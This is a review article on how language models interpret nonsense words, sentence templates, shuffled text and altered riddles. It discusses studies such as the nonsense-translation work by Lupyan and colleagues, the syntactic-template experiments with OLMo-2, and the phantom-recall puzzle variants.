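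Memory could also explain part of the difference between genres. The best translations of fiction and screenplays were of famous works, and podcast transcripts are less likely to be famous. The researchers found that differences in vocabulary didn't explain the poor results for speech, but this doesn't rule out an effect of fame.

To test the role of memory directly, Lupyan and Yang put together nine pairs of passages. Each pair had one passage from a source known to be in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, and an unpublished student essay on the same topic. One pair, for example, was about *Testament of Youth*, Vera Brittain's memoir of the First World War. The texts from training averaged .69 and the unpublished ones .61, and the difference wasn't statistically reliable. (The *t* of .11 and the *p* of .75 that they report don't match, so one is probably a misprint, but neither would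 count as significant.)

These results don't rule out an effect of memory. There are only nine pairs, and the gap of .08 is half the .16 that separates the average translation from a random text. The good scores of the unpublished essays are better evidence that the model can translate passages it hasn't memorized. One of these essays scored .92, while a Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic scored only .54.

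That essay is about a film, and its first sentence introduces "Chow Mo-wan, who moves into an apartment downtown with his spouse". The program turned the name into "Wourge Phrear-gwurr". The model wrote that "we meet a man, Chow, who moves into an apartment building with his wife". The essay was unpublished, so the model can't have memorized the sentence, but it presumably knew the film, and the hyphen in the name may have helped. Using that knowledge seems fair, though, because a person who recognized a film from a garbled plot summary would also have understood the summary.

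### Dutch bacon, MSG and a football report

A text that is both new and about nothing famous tests the objection better. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used a Reddit post from the day of their experiment, and Cybernetic Forests describes it as more interesting than the legal passage for that reason. The writer had bought ontbijtspek, a Dutch bacon, eaten a slice at home and then wondered whether it was safe to eat raw.

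The model turned this into a post about MSG, the flavour enhancer. In it, someone shopping at a Chinese grocery with their partner buys MSG, tastes a pinch at home, reads the label and starts to worry. When the researchers then restored one word, "Netherlands", the model wrote about rookvlees, a Dutch smoked beef. The table compares phrases from the four versions.

| Original | Nonsense | Translation without the hint | Translation with "Netherlands" |
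|---|---|---|---|
| ontbijtspek | psive | MSG | rookvlees |
| supposed to be cooked | phrisped to be tryleed | supposed to be avoided | needs to be cooked |
| served on bread raw | strarmed on scrosque sprebb | praising it in authentic cooking | put it on bread cold |
| safe to eat raw | shradge to ghyp sprebb | okay to use | safe to eat straight from the package |
| smoked | gharled | seasoning | smoked |
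| heat thoroughly | phelse phroose | flavor enhancer | raw beef |

Even without the hint, the model recovered an embarrassed question about whether a food is safe, the shopping trip with a partner, the tasting, the late look at the label and the contradictory advice online. It wrongly guessed that the food was "MSG", but the guess was reasonable because many foods fit the story.

The hint changed much more than the country. The model now recovered "cooked", "bread" and "smoked" exactly, although they were still nonsense in the input. Where it had written that the person searched "on Google and Wikipedia", it now wrote "in both English and Dutch". If the model had a general problem with individual words, one extra word about geography shouldn't fix so many of them. It seems much more likely that the model had lacked information that the hint then supplied.

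Other mistakes were avoidable because the input contained enough information to translate the word correctly. The string "sprebb" stands for "raw" and appears three times. With the hint, the model translated it as "raw", then as "cold", then as "straight from the package". Each translation makes sense in its own sentence, but the same string should have the same meaning each time, and a careful translator would have noticed that "raw" works in all three places. The model instead used what sounded natural in each sentence.

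The last row matters most in practice. The instructions on the package were to heat the bacon thoroughly, which more or less answers the question. In the translation, this warning became the description "raw beef". Somebody who read only the translation would understand the writer's worry but miss the instruction that addresses it.

The football report, a snippet from the sports network ESPN, has both kinds of error. The translation is still a football report, but it names the wrong teams. This is expected, because the program had replaced the names and a sentence's grammar doesn't depend on which team it is about. The model also turned "mediocrity" into "steady growth". These would fit in many of the same places (a team can have years of either), but they give opposite impressions of how the team is doing, so this error changes the point of the story in a way the wrong names don't. It is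 harder to say whether the model could have recovered "mediocrity". The rest of a report often contains clues about whether things are going well, but here those clues were mostly nonsense too.

A fair count of word errors would therefore exclude words that no reader could have recovered. Counting every wrong noun exaggerates the weakness, especially since the prompt told models to be specific even when they had to guess. In one translation of the legal passage, a Gemini model marked its uncertainty by writing "cigarettes [or specific regulated products]" and putting "[a State]" where the original has Massachusetts. The model had identified where the text left the answer open, and wasn't confused about what a hearing aid is.

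### Learning the words of an invented world

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also had a model play *The Gostak*, a 2001 text adventure by Carl Muckenhoupt. The player types short commands and the program describes what happens, so the model could check its guesses, which it can't do in the translation task. Muckenhoupt kept English grammar and small words but invented almost everything else. The game begins "at the delcot of tondam, where doshes deave".

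The title comes from an old example sentence, "The gostak distims the doshes". Readers can tell that a gostak is able to distim things and that there is more than one dosh. As the essay *The Gostak* points out, this is enough for a player to type a valid command without knowing what distimming does. Players learn the vocabulary by trying words and keeping notes on the replies.

The model had to do the same, and it could define the words only after playing. After ten minutes, it had a short dictionary. It correctly described a "dape" as a command that the game recognizes and the "gostak" as the character the player controls. Other entries were wrong, at least if human players are right. The model defined "reb" as "do" and "tunk" as "strike", but according to the essay they mean to look and to examine. It took "jirf" for a movement, while human players read it as something like a compass direction.

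"Strike" is an understandable guess for "tunks" in "A gitch tunks you from the hoggam", since a strange creature could as easily hit someone as look them over. The model then sensibly tried to tunk the gitch back to see what would happen, but it typed "tunik" instead of "tunk", and the game didn't recognize the command.

The model understood the sentence well enough to plan a useful experiment, then ruined it by miscopying a four-letter word. Unlike the hearing aids, this word was in the input. We can't tell from one transcript why the model miscopied it or how often this happens. But because the game accepts only exact spellings, a small spelling error can keep a model from ever learning what a word means.

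The game is also an imperfect test. It has been available since 2001, so a model may have been trained on text from it, although the wrong definitions suggest that this one wasn't repeating a player's dictionary. Some words may also have no right answer, since Muckenhoupt has said that a few of them don't correspond to anything real.

### Why some models fail

Only reasoning models translated the nonsense passages well. Gemini 3 Pro did best, ahead of GPT-5.1, and smaller models mostly failed.

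The failure of base models may be poor evidence of what they have learned. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) describes a similar gap with grammar. A researcher can tell from a base model's probabilities that it distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, yet the model seems unable to judge a sentence when asked. Because a base model treats a request as text to continue, it might contain the patterns needed for translation and still never produce one.

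That explanation doesn't work for instruction-tuned models, which do follow requests, so something about reasoning itself must help. One possibility is that it makes up for a chatbot's inability to look ahead. The chatbot reads the first nonsense words without the later sentences that would help explain them. Writing out steps would let it return to the beginning with a topic in mind, try a meaning and change it if it doesn't fit. Lupyan and Yang don't know how the models do it, so this is only a guess.

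Models also need some English to work from. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers took text in a language that the model had to treat as unknown and consistently replaced each letter with another. They told GPT-5.1 to decipher the text and then translate it into English, but it came nowhere near succeeding. When the enciphered text was in a non-Latin script, the model's output wrongly described the cipher as mapping English words or letters onto that script. The researchers acknowledge that more training, more data or better instructions might change this.

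GPT-5.1 did much better with the nonsense passages than with the letter-cipher texts, even though a cipher keeps more information than random nonsense does. Anyone with the key can undo a cipher exactly. But the nonsense passages have a familiar framework of English word order, endings and small words, which the cipher texts lack. That supports the view that models rely on patterns of English rather than on a general ability to decode.

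### Other tests with invented words

Lupyan and Yang posted their study in February 2026 and revised it in May, and the Cognitive Science Society has since published it. Nobody else seems to have repeated the translation experiment. It would be worth repeating because the results come only from English, the main numbers come from one model, and better models now exist. The reasoning models in the study largely agreed on which passages were hard, though, with correlations of about .7.

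Models may not all treat nonsense alike. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured the distance between a model's internal vectors for each pair of sentences, then checked whether other models order the pairs the same way. On ordinary web text, agreement was about .53 overall but only about .10 among each sentence's closest neighbours. Models agree much more on which sentences are very different than on which are slightly different. Agreement also fell when the researchers used nonsense sentences instead.

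The closest thing to independent support is an experiment in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026). English speakers often use the word for a container to mean its contents, as in "she drank the whole glass". When the researchers replaced familiar words with invented ones, the models could still work out the meaning from the preceding context, and they preferred the same kind of reading that people do.

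In a second experiment, the same models did worse. English speakers avoid putting a certain group of adjectives, such as "asleep", before a noun. They say "the child is asleep" but not "the asleep child". Models follow this pattern with adjectives they know but, unlike people, don't extend it to invented adjectives of the same type. The researchers caution that the models may not have recognized the invented words as members of the group, in which case they would have had no reason to apply the pattern.

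*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* reports similar results from experiments with the invented verb "blorked". People who had learned the verb did about equally well on active and passive test sentences. The models were reliably worse on passive ones and mostly failed to transfer the verb to new sentence structures at all. The translation task doesn't require this transfer, because each nonsense verb appears in a sentence that already shows how it behaves. A model can therefore translate the verb well without being able to use it in a sentence with a different structure.

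## When sentence structure outweighs the words in it

Sentence structure helps a model translate nonsense because it limits what the missing words could be. Relying on structure could also cause mistakes. If one kind of sentence is nearly always about one topic, a model might go by the structure even when the words don't fit.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this with syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. "When was Rome founded?" has the same one. A template can become a misleading cue if it is much more common in one subject area than in text as a whole:

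P(template | subject area) ≫ P(template)

Suppose that half of all geography questions followed the Paris template, but only 1% of all questions did. A model could learn to treat the template as a sign that the answer is a country. This would usually work, so training would do little to correct it.

### Five versions of one question

The researchers compare five versions of each prompt:

| Version | Example | Same template? | Same meaning? |
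|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

"France" is the right answer to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. The other two versions have no right answer, so a model that still answers "France" may be responding to the template.

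The model may also be responding to the name. "Paris" and "France" occur together so often that "Paris" alone could lead the model to answer "France", whatever the rest of the sentence is. To check this, the researchers also put each name into a template from a different subject area. A model that has only memorized the pair should still answer "France", but accuracy should drop if the model has linked the template to its subject area.

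### Training a model to link templates with subjects

It is hard to know which templates a finished model has linked to which subjects, so the researchers created the links themselves. They further trained OLMo-2, a family of open models with 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 21,606 sentences built from Wikipedia facts. The facts were of 17 kinds, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, and each kind had its own template.

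At test time, a model had to supply the missing name. The table shows the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and, as an example, the wording used for countries. In the last column, the names appear in a template for another kind of fact.

| Version | Wording for "Paris … France" | Own template | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | .94 | .40 |
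| Synonym | is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | .93 | .42 |
| Antonym | is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | .93 | .56 |
| Random words | operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | .13 | .24 |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between | .84 | .50 |

The model had the facts, since it completed 94% of the exact prompts correctly. With another area's template, it gave the expected answer less than half as often. The smaller models' scores also fell, from .93 to .42 with 1 billion parameters and from .92 to .51 with 7 billion. Versions without instruction tuning did about the same.

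Accuracy on paraphrases within the subject area did rise with model size, from .53 in the smallest model to .84 in the largest, so the larger models depended less on the trained sentence pattern.

The antonym result is weaker evidence than it looks. To "lack a superficial detachment" from France is more or less to be attached to it, so a model that took every word into account could still reasonably finish the sentence with "France".

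The exact prompts have a different problem, which is that their wording fits more than one fact. Paris has a "fundamental association" with France, but also with the Seine and with fashion. The wording was deliberately vague so that words like "located" wouldn't reveal the subject, but this left the sentence pattern as the main clue to which fact was wanted.

This makes some of the mistakes look sensible. Given the prompt "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", the model answered "province". The expected answer was "Spain", but the template came from facts about what kind of thing something is, so the model had applied what it learned in training. The experiment shows that models can learn to choose a kind of fact from the form of a sentence, but not that they would ignore a word like "country" if the prompt contained one.

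### Why "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is a misleading example

In the paper's best-known example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". Zewe writes in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often still gave the correct answer when the question was complete nonsense.

When the words were random, sentence structure alone was seldom enough for the instruction-tuned models to answer correctly. Within the subject area, they got only 24%, 22% and 13% of these prompts right, from the smallest model to the largest.

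Even these few correct answers may have come from the name. With random words in another area's template, the same three models scored .25, .27 and .24. If the template were producing the answers, the models should have done better with the right template than with the wrong one, but they did slightly worse.

Shaib and colleagues expect a model that relies on the link between template and subject to do well with both antonyms and random words, but their models did well only with antonyms. Function words might explain the difference. The antonym wording keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the training sentence, while the random wording keeps only "to". The models may have recognized the sentence from its structure and function words together. Because the random wording changes both content words and function words, the experiment can't separate their effects.

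Some answers also suggest that models were still using the words. After "Fuzzy toasters sing that Massachusetts cheerfully evaporates within", one model continued with "days of its passage" instead of the expected "Boston". The phrase follows "within" naturally, even though the sentence is absurd.

### Mixed results in existing models

The researchers then looked for the same effect in models they hadn't trained themselves. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions written from fixed templates. One of these tasks is to label tweets from a dataset called Sentiment140 as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows accuracy within the subject area, then across areas:

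| Version | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-4-Maverick | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | .85 → .48 | .33 → .33 | .69 → .36 |
| Antonym | .46 → .33 | .67 → .22 | .50 → .14 |
| Random words | .15 → .14 | .83 → .56 | .50 → .50 |
| Paraphrase | .59 → .24 | .50 → .67 | .75 → .57 |

The models show no consistent pattern. OLMo-2-7B does much worse with antonyms than with synonyms even within the subject area, so it is clearly using the words. Llama-4-Maverick does best with random words. Its scores within the subject area are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests a very small sample.

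A second task, E-SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy hardly changes across areas, which the researchers interpret as a sign of memorization. Within the area, GPT-4o scores .89 with antonyms or random words but only .44 with synonyms, which is hard to explain however it reads the instruction.

The way the researchers defined subject areas also makes a drop likely. They didn't know exactly which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as within the area if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and as part of another area if it had not. If you sorted exam questions into those a student got right and those they got wrong, then reworded them all, the student would probably do better on the first group even if sentence structure made no difference.

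The scoring also causes problems. One antonym prompt asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, what the attitude of a tweet was *not*. The tweet was positive, so the model's answer, "neutral", was correct, but the expected output was still "positive".

Of these models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on the two tasks, and the researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative. They didn't test reasoning models. So the evidence that training can create a link between template and subject is much stronger than the evidence that such links cause many errors in existing models.

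*Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) finds that models sometimes fail a math word problem because its phrasing is unfamiliar, even though they can solve others with the same logic. Rewriting the question with the sentence structure of a problem the model solved often corrects the answer. This suggests that the model could do the math but didn't select the right method. The rewriting also simplifies the sentences, however, so familiarity may not be the only reason it helps.

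### Nonsense that older models rated as natural

Earlier research found that models can prefer a nonsensical sentence to a normal one. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compared nine models with 100 native English speakers. People saw two eight-word sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to come across. The researchers determined each model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gave the two sentences.

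Researchers used disagreements between models to find difficult sentences. A program replaced words in a sentence so that one model's probability for it fell while another's stayed high. When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the human answers show which.

BERT, a model from 2018, gave "This is the week you have been dying" a higher probability than "That is the narrative we have been sold". All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence. GPT-2 matched human choices best overall, but it rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" as more probable than "You can reach his stories on an instant". Every model accepted some altered sentences that people rejected in favour of the originals.

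"This is the week you have been dying" reads normally until its last word. But the researchers searched for sentences that would fool a model, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary text. On randomly chosen pairs of Reddit sentences, they found no significant differences between the models. Even a table of how often pairs of words occur together did quite well.

The study is also old. None of its nine models was a chatbot, although the US National Science Foundation's summary, *Verbal nonsense reveals limitations of AI chatbots*, mentions ChatGPT.

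Two newer small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, make the opposite mistake by rating odd sentences as less sensible than people do. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) asked people and both models to rate 200 such sentences from 1 (nonsense) to 7 (makes sense). Llama's most common rating was 1, while people's ratings were spread fairly evenly across the scale.

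Yet the models could often explain the sentences they had rated so low. People gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest rating, but raised it to 6 after reading a context written by Llama, in which flashes of lightning make the objects in a portrait seem to run. Across all the sentences, contexts from the two models raised the human rating about three quarters of the time. The models' low ratings may therefore mean that they don't generate a context unless asked for one.

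These results show that models sometimes reject a sentence even when its grammar is normal. Newer models may still have the older problem, though, because asking for a rating is different from comparing probabilities.

### Shuffling the words

Shuffling a sentence keeps its words but destroys its structure, the reverse of the random-word test. Older models often succeeded on shuffled sentences, so structure did not always outweigh words for them. This led to the opposite complaint, that they ignored word order.

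Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, used a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They shuffled the words within both sentences in 100 ways. For 98.7% of the examples, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave the right label to at least one shuffled version.

That number sounds dramatic but means very little. A program that guessed at random among the three labels would be right at least once in 100 tries with probability

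1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰ > 99.99%

A better measure is the share of shuffled versions that RoBERTa labelled correctly. For examples it had labelled correctly in the normal order, this share averaged about 71%. Random guessing would give 33%, and a program that ignored word order would give 100%. Word order therefore affected RoBERTa, but less than one might expect.

Two human experts scored only 58% and 38% on shuffled examples. Comparing these scores with RoBERTa's is unfair, though, because the researchers had picked only examples that RoBERTa got right.

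Often the words alone are enough to work out the answer. In one example, the task is to decide whether "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" follows from a sentence about boats that lie within feet of bars and restaurants. The words fit together in only a few plausible ways. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) finds that shuffling the words hurts performance on nearly all tasks, but that the loss is small or absent if a language model first puts them in their most likely order. Chang and Bergen likewise note that only a minority of sentences need word order to settle their meaning.

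Sinha and colleagues also changed this behaviour by training RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled sentences. The share of examples with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on normal sentences didn't suffer. The network could evidently detect the shuffling, but its ordinary training hadn't required it to treat shuffled sentences differently.

In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) tested whether Llama 2 and Flan-T5 cope with shuffled text by silently putting it back in order. Shuffling the words within the facts supplied with a science question hardly affected the answers, but when asked for the original order, Llama 2 restored it in only 10% of cases and Flan-T5 in 21%. Removing the answer's keywords from the facts did far more damage than shuffling, so the models were probably relying on those words.

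*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) finds a similar gap with fixed expressions, which normally have only one accepted order. Models frequently explain a scrambled expression correctly but fail to restore it exactly, while people can often restore it.

### Word order in newer models

Whether newer models tolerate shuffled words depends heavily on the task. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three models write out their reasoning. They then shuffled all the words of that reasoning, left the original question in order, and asked for an immediate answer.

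On competition mathematics, OLMo-3.1 stayed at about 78% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at about 89%, while GPT-OSS fell from 91% to 62%. On programming problems, all three got much worse, with OLMo-3.1 falling from 56% to almost zero. Replacing the words in the mathematical reasoning with random ones left accuracy at 3% or below.

The shuffled mathematics text usually still contained the answer, and hiding the answer in GPT-OSS's unshuffled reasoning cut its accuracy from 91% to 73%. The models mostly needed to find the right number, so these results don't show that they could reason from jumbled text. A program, unlike a single number, depends on the order of its parts.

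The meaning of ordinary sentences can depend on word order in the same way. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" contain the same words but describe opposite events, while "the author was saved by the lawyer" describes the first event in a different form. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal vectors of such sentences in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Human similarity ratings reflected who saved whom, but the similarity of the vectors reflected grammatical form instead.

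Some of the models' attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer) still reliably distinguished the rescuer from the rescued, whatever the form of the sentence. But this information had little influence on the vector for the whole sentence.

Experiments on more recent models show where in the network word order starts to matter. Wu and Khosla compared pairs of models, giving one model normal sentences and the other altered versions. Paraphrasing barely reduced the agreement between their vectors, from .47 to .44, but scrambling the words cut it to .22. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals almost as well as intact ones did, and better than paraphrases. In later layers, the paraphrases moved closer to the originals and matched them better than the scrambled sentences did.

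## Riddles with one or two words changed

A cowboy can ride in on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday without any trick, but a model asked how he did it may still answer that Friday is his horse. The word "Monday" appears in the riddle, unlike the missing words in the nonsense passages, so the mistake must come from how the model uses it.

Several groups of researchers have measured how often this happens. They found it was common in models from 2025 and early 2026, and less common when they also disguised the riddle. The evidence on whether reasoning mode helps is mixed.

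### Thirty riddles without their tricks

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and rewrote each one so that a literal answer is enough. In their version of the cowboy riddle, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. In another, "Has keys but can't open locks" becomes "Has keys and can open locks", which changes the answer from a piano to a locksmith. A few riddles needed more than one or two words changed. One original offers a choice between a room on fire, a room with an assassin and a room with a lion that hasn't eaten in three years and so must be dead. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion last ate three days ago.

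Nine models answered each of the 60 riddles ten times, giving 5,400 responses. The researchers asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 adults six riddles each, to answer on paper with no time limit.

Models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from answering as if there were a trick when there wasn't one.

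The averages hide very large differences between models. The last column comes from a memory test described below.

| Model | Originals correct | Altered correct | Trick answers to altered riddles | Originals recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 91% | 3% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 62% | 37% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80% | 53% | 42% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 52% | 36% | 10% |
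| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 48% | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 47% | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 44% | 68% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84% | 38% | 64% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 30% | 78% | 43% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the original riddles and the worst on the altered ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, got about twice as many altered riddles right. *MedEinst* (2026) sets a similar trap in medicine by subtly changing the evidence in a case so that the diagnosis should change too. It finds no meaningful link between a model's size and how well it resists the trap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best at diagnosing the original cases, yet it fell into the trap 60.9% of the time.

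The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, but this removed only 8 of 600 answers, so almost all participants were apparently new to the riddles and had no remembered answer to repeat. The models, however, had probably seen many of the riddles in training. A fairer test would teach people the original riddles first, since people also miss swapped words in sentences they know well.

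The form of the questions also encourages models to look for a trick. One altered riddle describes a boat full of people with more than one person on board, then asks how that is possible. Nobody would normally ask this, so it is reasonable to suspect a catch. But people who read the same questions gave trick answers to only 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

### Why the horse can count as a correct answer

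Before the experiment, the researchers planned to accept one answer per riddle, but while scoring they found that some riddles have several sound answers. For example, three girls sharing one umbrella might stay dry because it isn't raining, which is the intended answer, or because the umbrella is big. So they also accepted alternatives that logically solve the riddle. They call this permissive scoring, and all the percentages above use it.

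As a result, a model gets credit on the altered cowboy riddle for answering that the horse is called Sunday and that the man left on a Monday. The answer is needlessly elaborate, but it fits the text and takes "Monday" into account. A model can therefore look for a trick and still be right, so the share of trick answers doesn't simply measure how often models miss a word.

The scoring rule affects people's scores the most. Under the rule first planned, they would have scored 36.7% instead of 50.5% on the original riddles, and 77.4% instead of 80.5% on the altered ones. The models did worse on the altered riddles under either rule.

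### Does remembering the riddle cause the mistake?

A model that has memorized a riddle and its answer might repeat the answer when only part of the riddle matches. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The first 20% often wasn't enough to identify the riddle, and after 60% little remained except a stock ending like "How is that possible?" They scored each attempt by the longest series of words it shared with the original in the same order.

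All nine models could recite the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost perfectly, but there were other riddles that none of them could recite. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase in recall of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. That would lower a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle to about 43%.

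That effect is real but modest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles, yet one got 30% of the altered versions right and the other 91%. Evidently, a model can remember a riddle very well and still detect that it has been altered.

The link between recall and errors could also arise because famous riddles are harder to alter cleanly. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by changing how familiar a puzzle looks while keeping its logic.

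One of their puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The island's chameleons can never all become the same colour, though proving this takes some mathematics. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle is trivial, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. The researchers then retold the easy version with football fans who switch clubs.

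GPT-4o solved 75% of the 97 original puzzles but only 20% of the easy versions. The researchers retold 64 of the easy versions in a new setting, and all nine models tested on them did better on the retold versions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55% to 66% and o3's from 75% to 80%. This is good evidence that the familiar wording itself makes the models more likely to fail. But GPT-4o still failed almost half of the retold puzzles, so familiarity can't explain all of its errors.

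A model can also answer correctly while still relying on the old puzzle. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all become one colour when there were 15 purple ones. It reused the mathematics from the original proof and found that the proof no longer ruled out this outcome. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up. Malek and colleagues found irrelevant material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions and in 76 of GPT-4o's.

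### Phantom recall

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles to look more closely at where the reasoning goes wrong. "Phantom recall" means confidently giving a memorized solution that no longer fits. In one variant, a man needs exactly four litres of water to escape, and one of his jugs already contains four litres. The correct number of pours is zero, but one model answered 1.

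The models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, o3 scored highest at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4%, while GPT-4o scored 29.5%. The five smaller open models scored between 22% and 50%.

Some variants replace the old trick with a new one. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The old answer is that the river is frozen, and the new one is that the dog is bald. A model that missed the new answer may have taken every word into account and just not come up with a bald dog.

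To classify the errors, the researchers split the open models' explanations into steps and checked each step's starting point and conclusion. About half of the steps were logically sound. Faulty starting points fell into these groups:

| Problem with the starting point | Share of such errors |
|---|---|
| True, but not enough to support the conclusion | 24–27% |
| An assumption that the puzzle doesn't support | 21–23% |
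| A distortion of what the puzzle states | 18–22% |
| An error carried over from an earlier step | 17–20% |
| An assumption wrongly derived from earlier information | 13–15% |

Missing or changing a word would mostly fall in the third group, which makes up only about a fifth of these errors. These numbers are rough because they come from just 50 explanations, which GPT-4o classified, matching human judgments 71% of the time.

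The researchers also wrote a longer prompt that told the model to read the puzzle twice, list the given facts, solve the puzzle step by step and check the answer, and that prohibited memorized solutions and unstated assumptions. All five open models improved, but not much, with gains from 4.7 percentage points for Llama to 10.1 for InternLM. The best of the five, Qwen, rose from 49.7% to 56.4%.

### Reasoning mode sometimes makes it worse

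The main limit of the riddle experiment is that, according to Fascendini and colleagues, none of the 5,400 responses used reasoning mode. They turned it off for Qwen3.5 because its answers took too long, and left the other models at their default settings. Whether any of those models reasoned without showing it is worth checking, especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it scored so much better than the rest.

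In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' results, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. Reasoning may explain much of this gap, but o3 is also newer and more capable in other ways. The gap was smaller for Claude, where the reasoning model solved 37 variants that the other Claude model missed and missed 25 that the other model solved.

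Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is more informative. Jang, Kim and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), using 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered competition math problems. One puzzle is based on a familiar one about breeding rabbits, which leads to the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). In the altered version, the two rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population never grows.

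They scored whether the final answer was correct and, separately, had another AI model judge whether the opening paragraphs of the response took the puzzle's conditions into account. The table shows the results for puzzles.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Conditions noticed, off | Conditions noticed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 86% | 97% |
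| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 94% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 89% | 80% |

With reasoning on, the two Qwen models identified the conditions more often but solved far fewer puzzles, so missing the changed words can't be their main problem. After identifying the change, they kept writing and gradually returned to the original puzzle.

The researchers tracked this drift by measuring whether each paragraph's embedding was more similar to that of the original problem's solution or the altered problem's solution. When a reasoning model reached a wrong answer, its later paragraphs were increasingly close to the original solution. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply.

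When the researchers cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short, its accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the unaltered problems fell from 73% to 29%. Long reasoning is useful on hard problems, but on the altered ones it mostly gave the model more time to turn an easy problem into a hard one.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the training of reasoning models has changed a lot since then. The closest recent evidence is from physics. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) uses problems in which a changed condition makes a familiar formula invalid. As a simple illustration, the usual formula for a pendulum's swing works only if the swing is small.

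Newer models still make this kind of mistake, though not on every test. Gemma 4 31B lost 28 percentage points on altered problems with reasoning off and 13 with it on. In three smaller models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Granite 4.2 8B, reasoning made the loss larger. No open model avoided the loss completely. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, both with reasoning off, lost between 12 and 32 points on one set of altered problems, but on another set they did about as well as on the originals.

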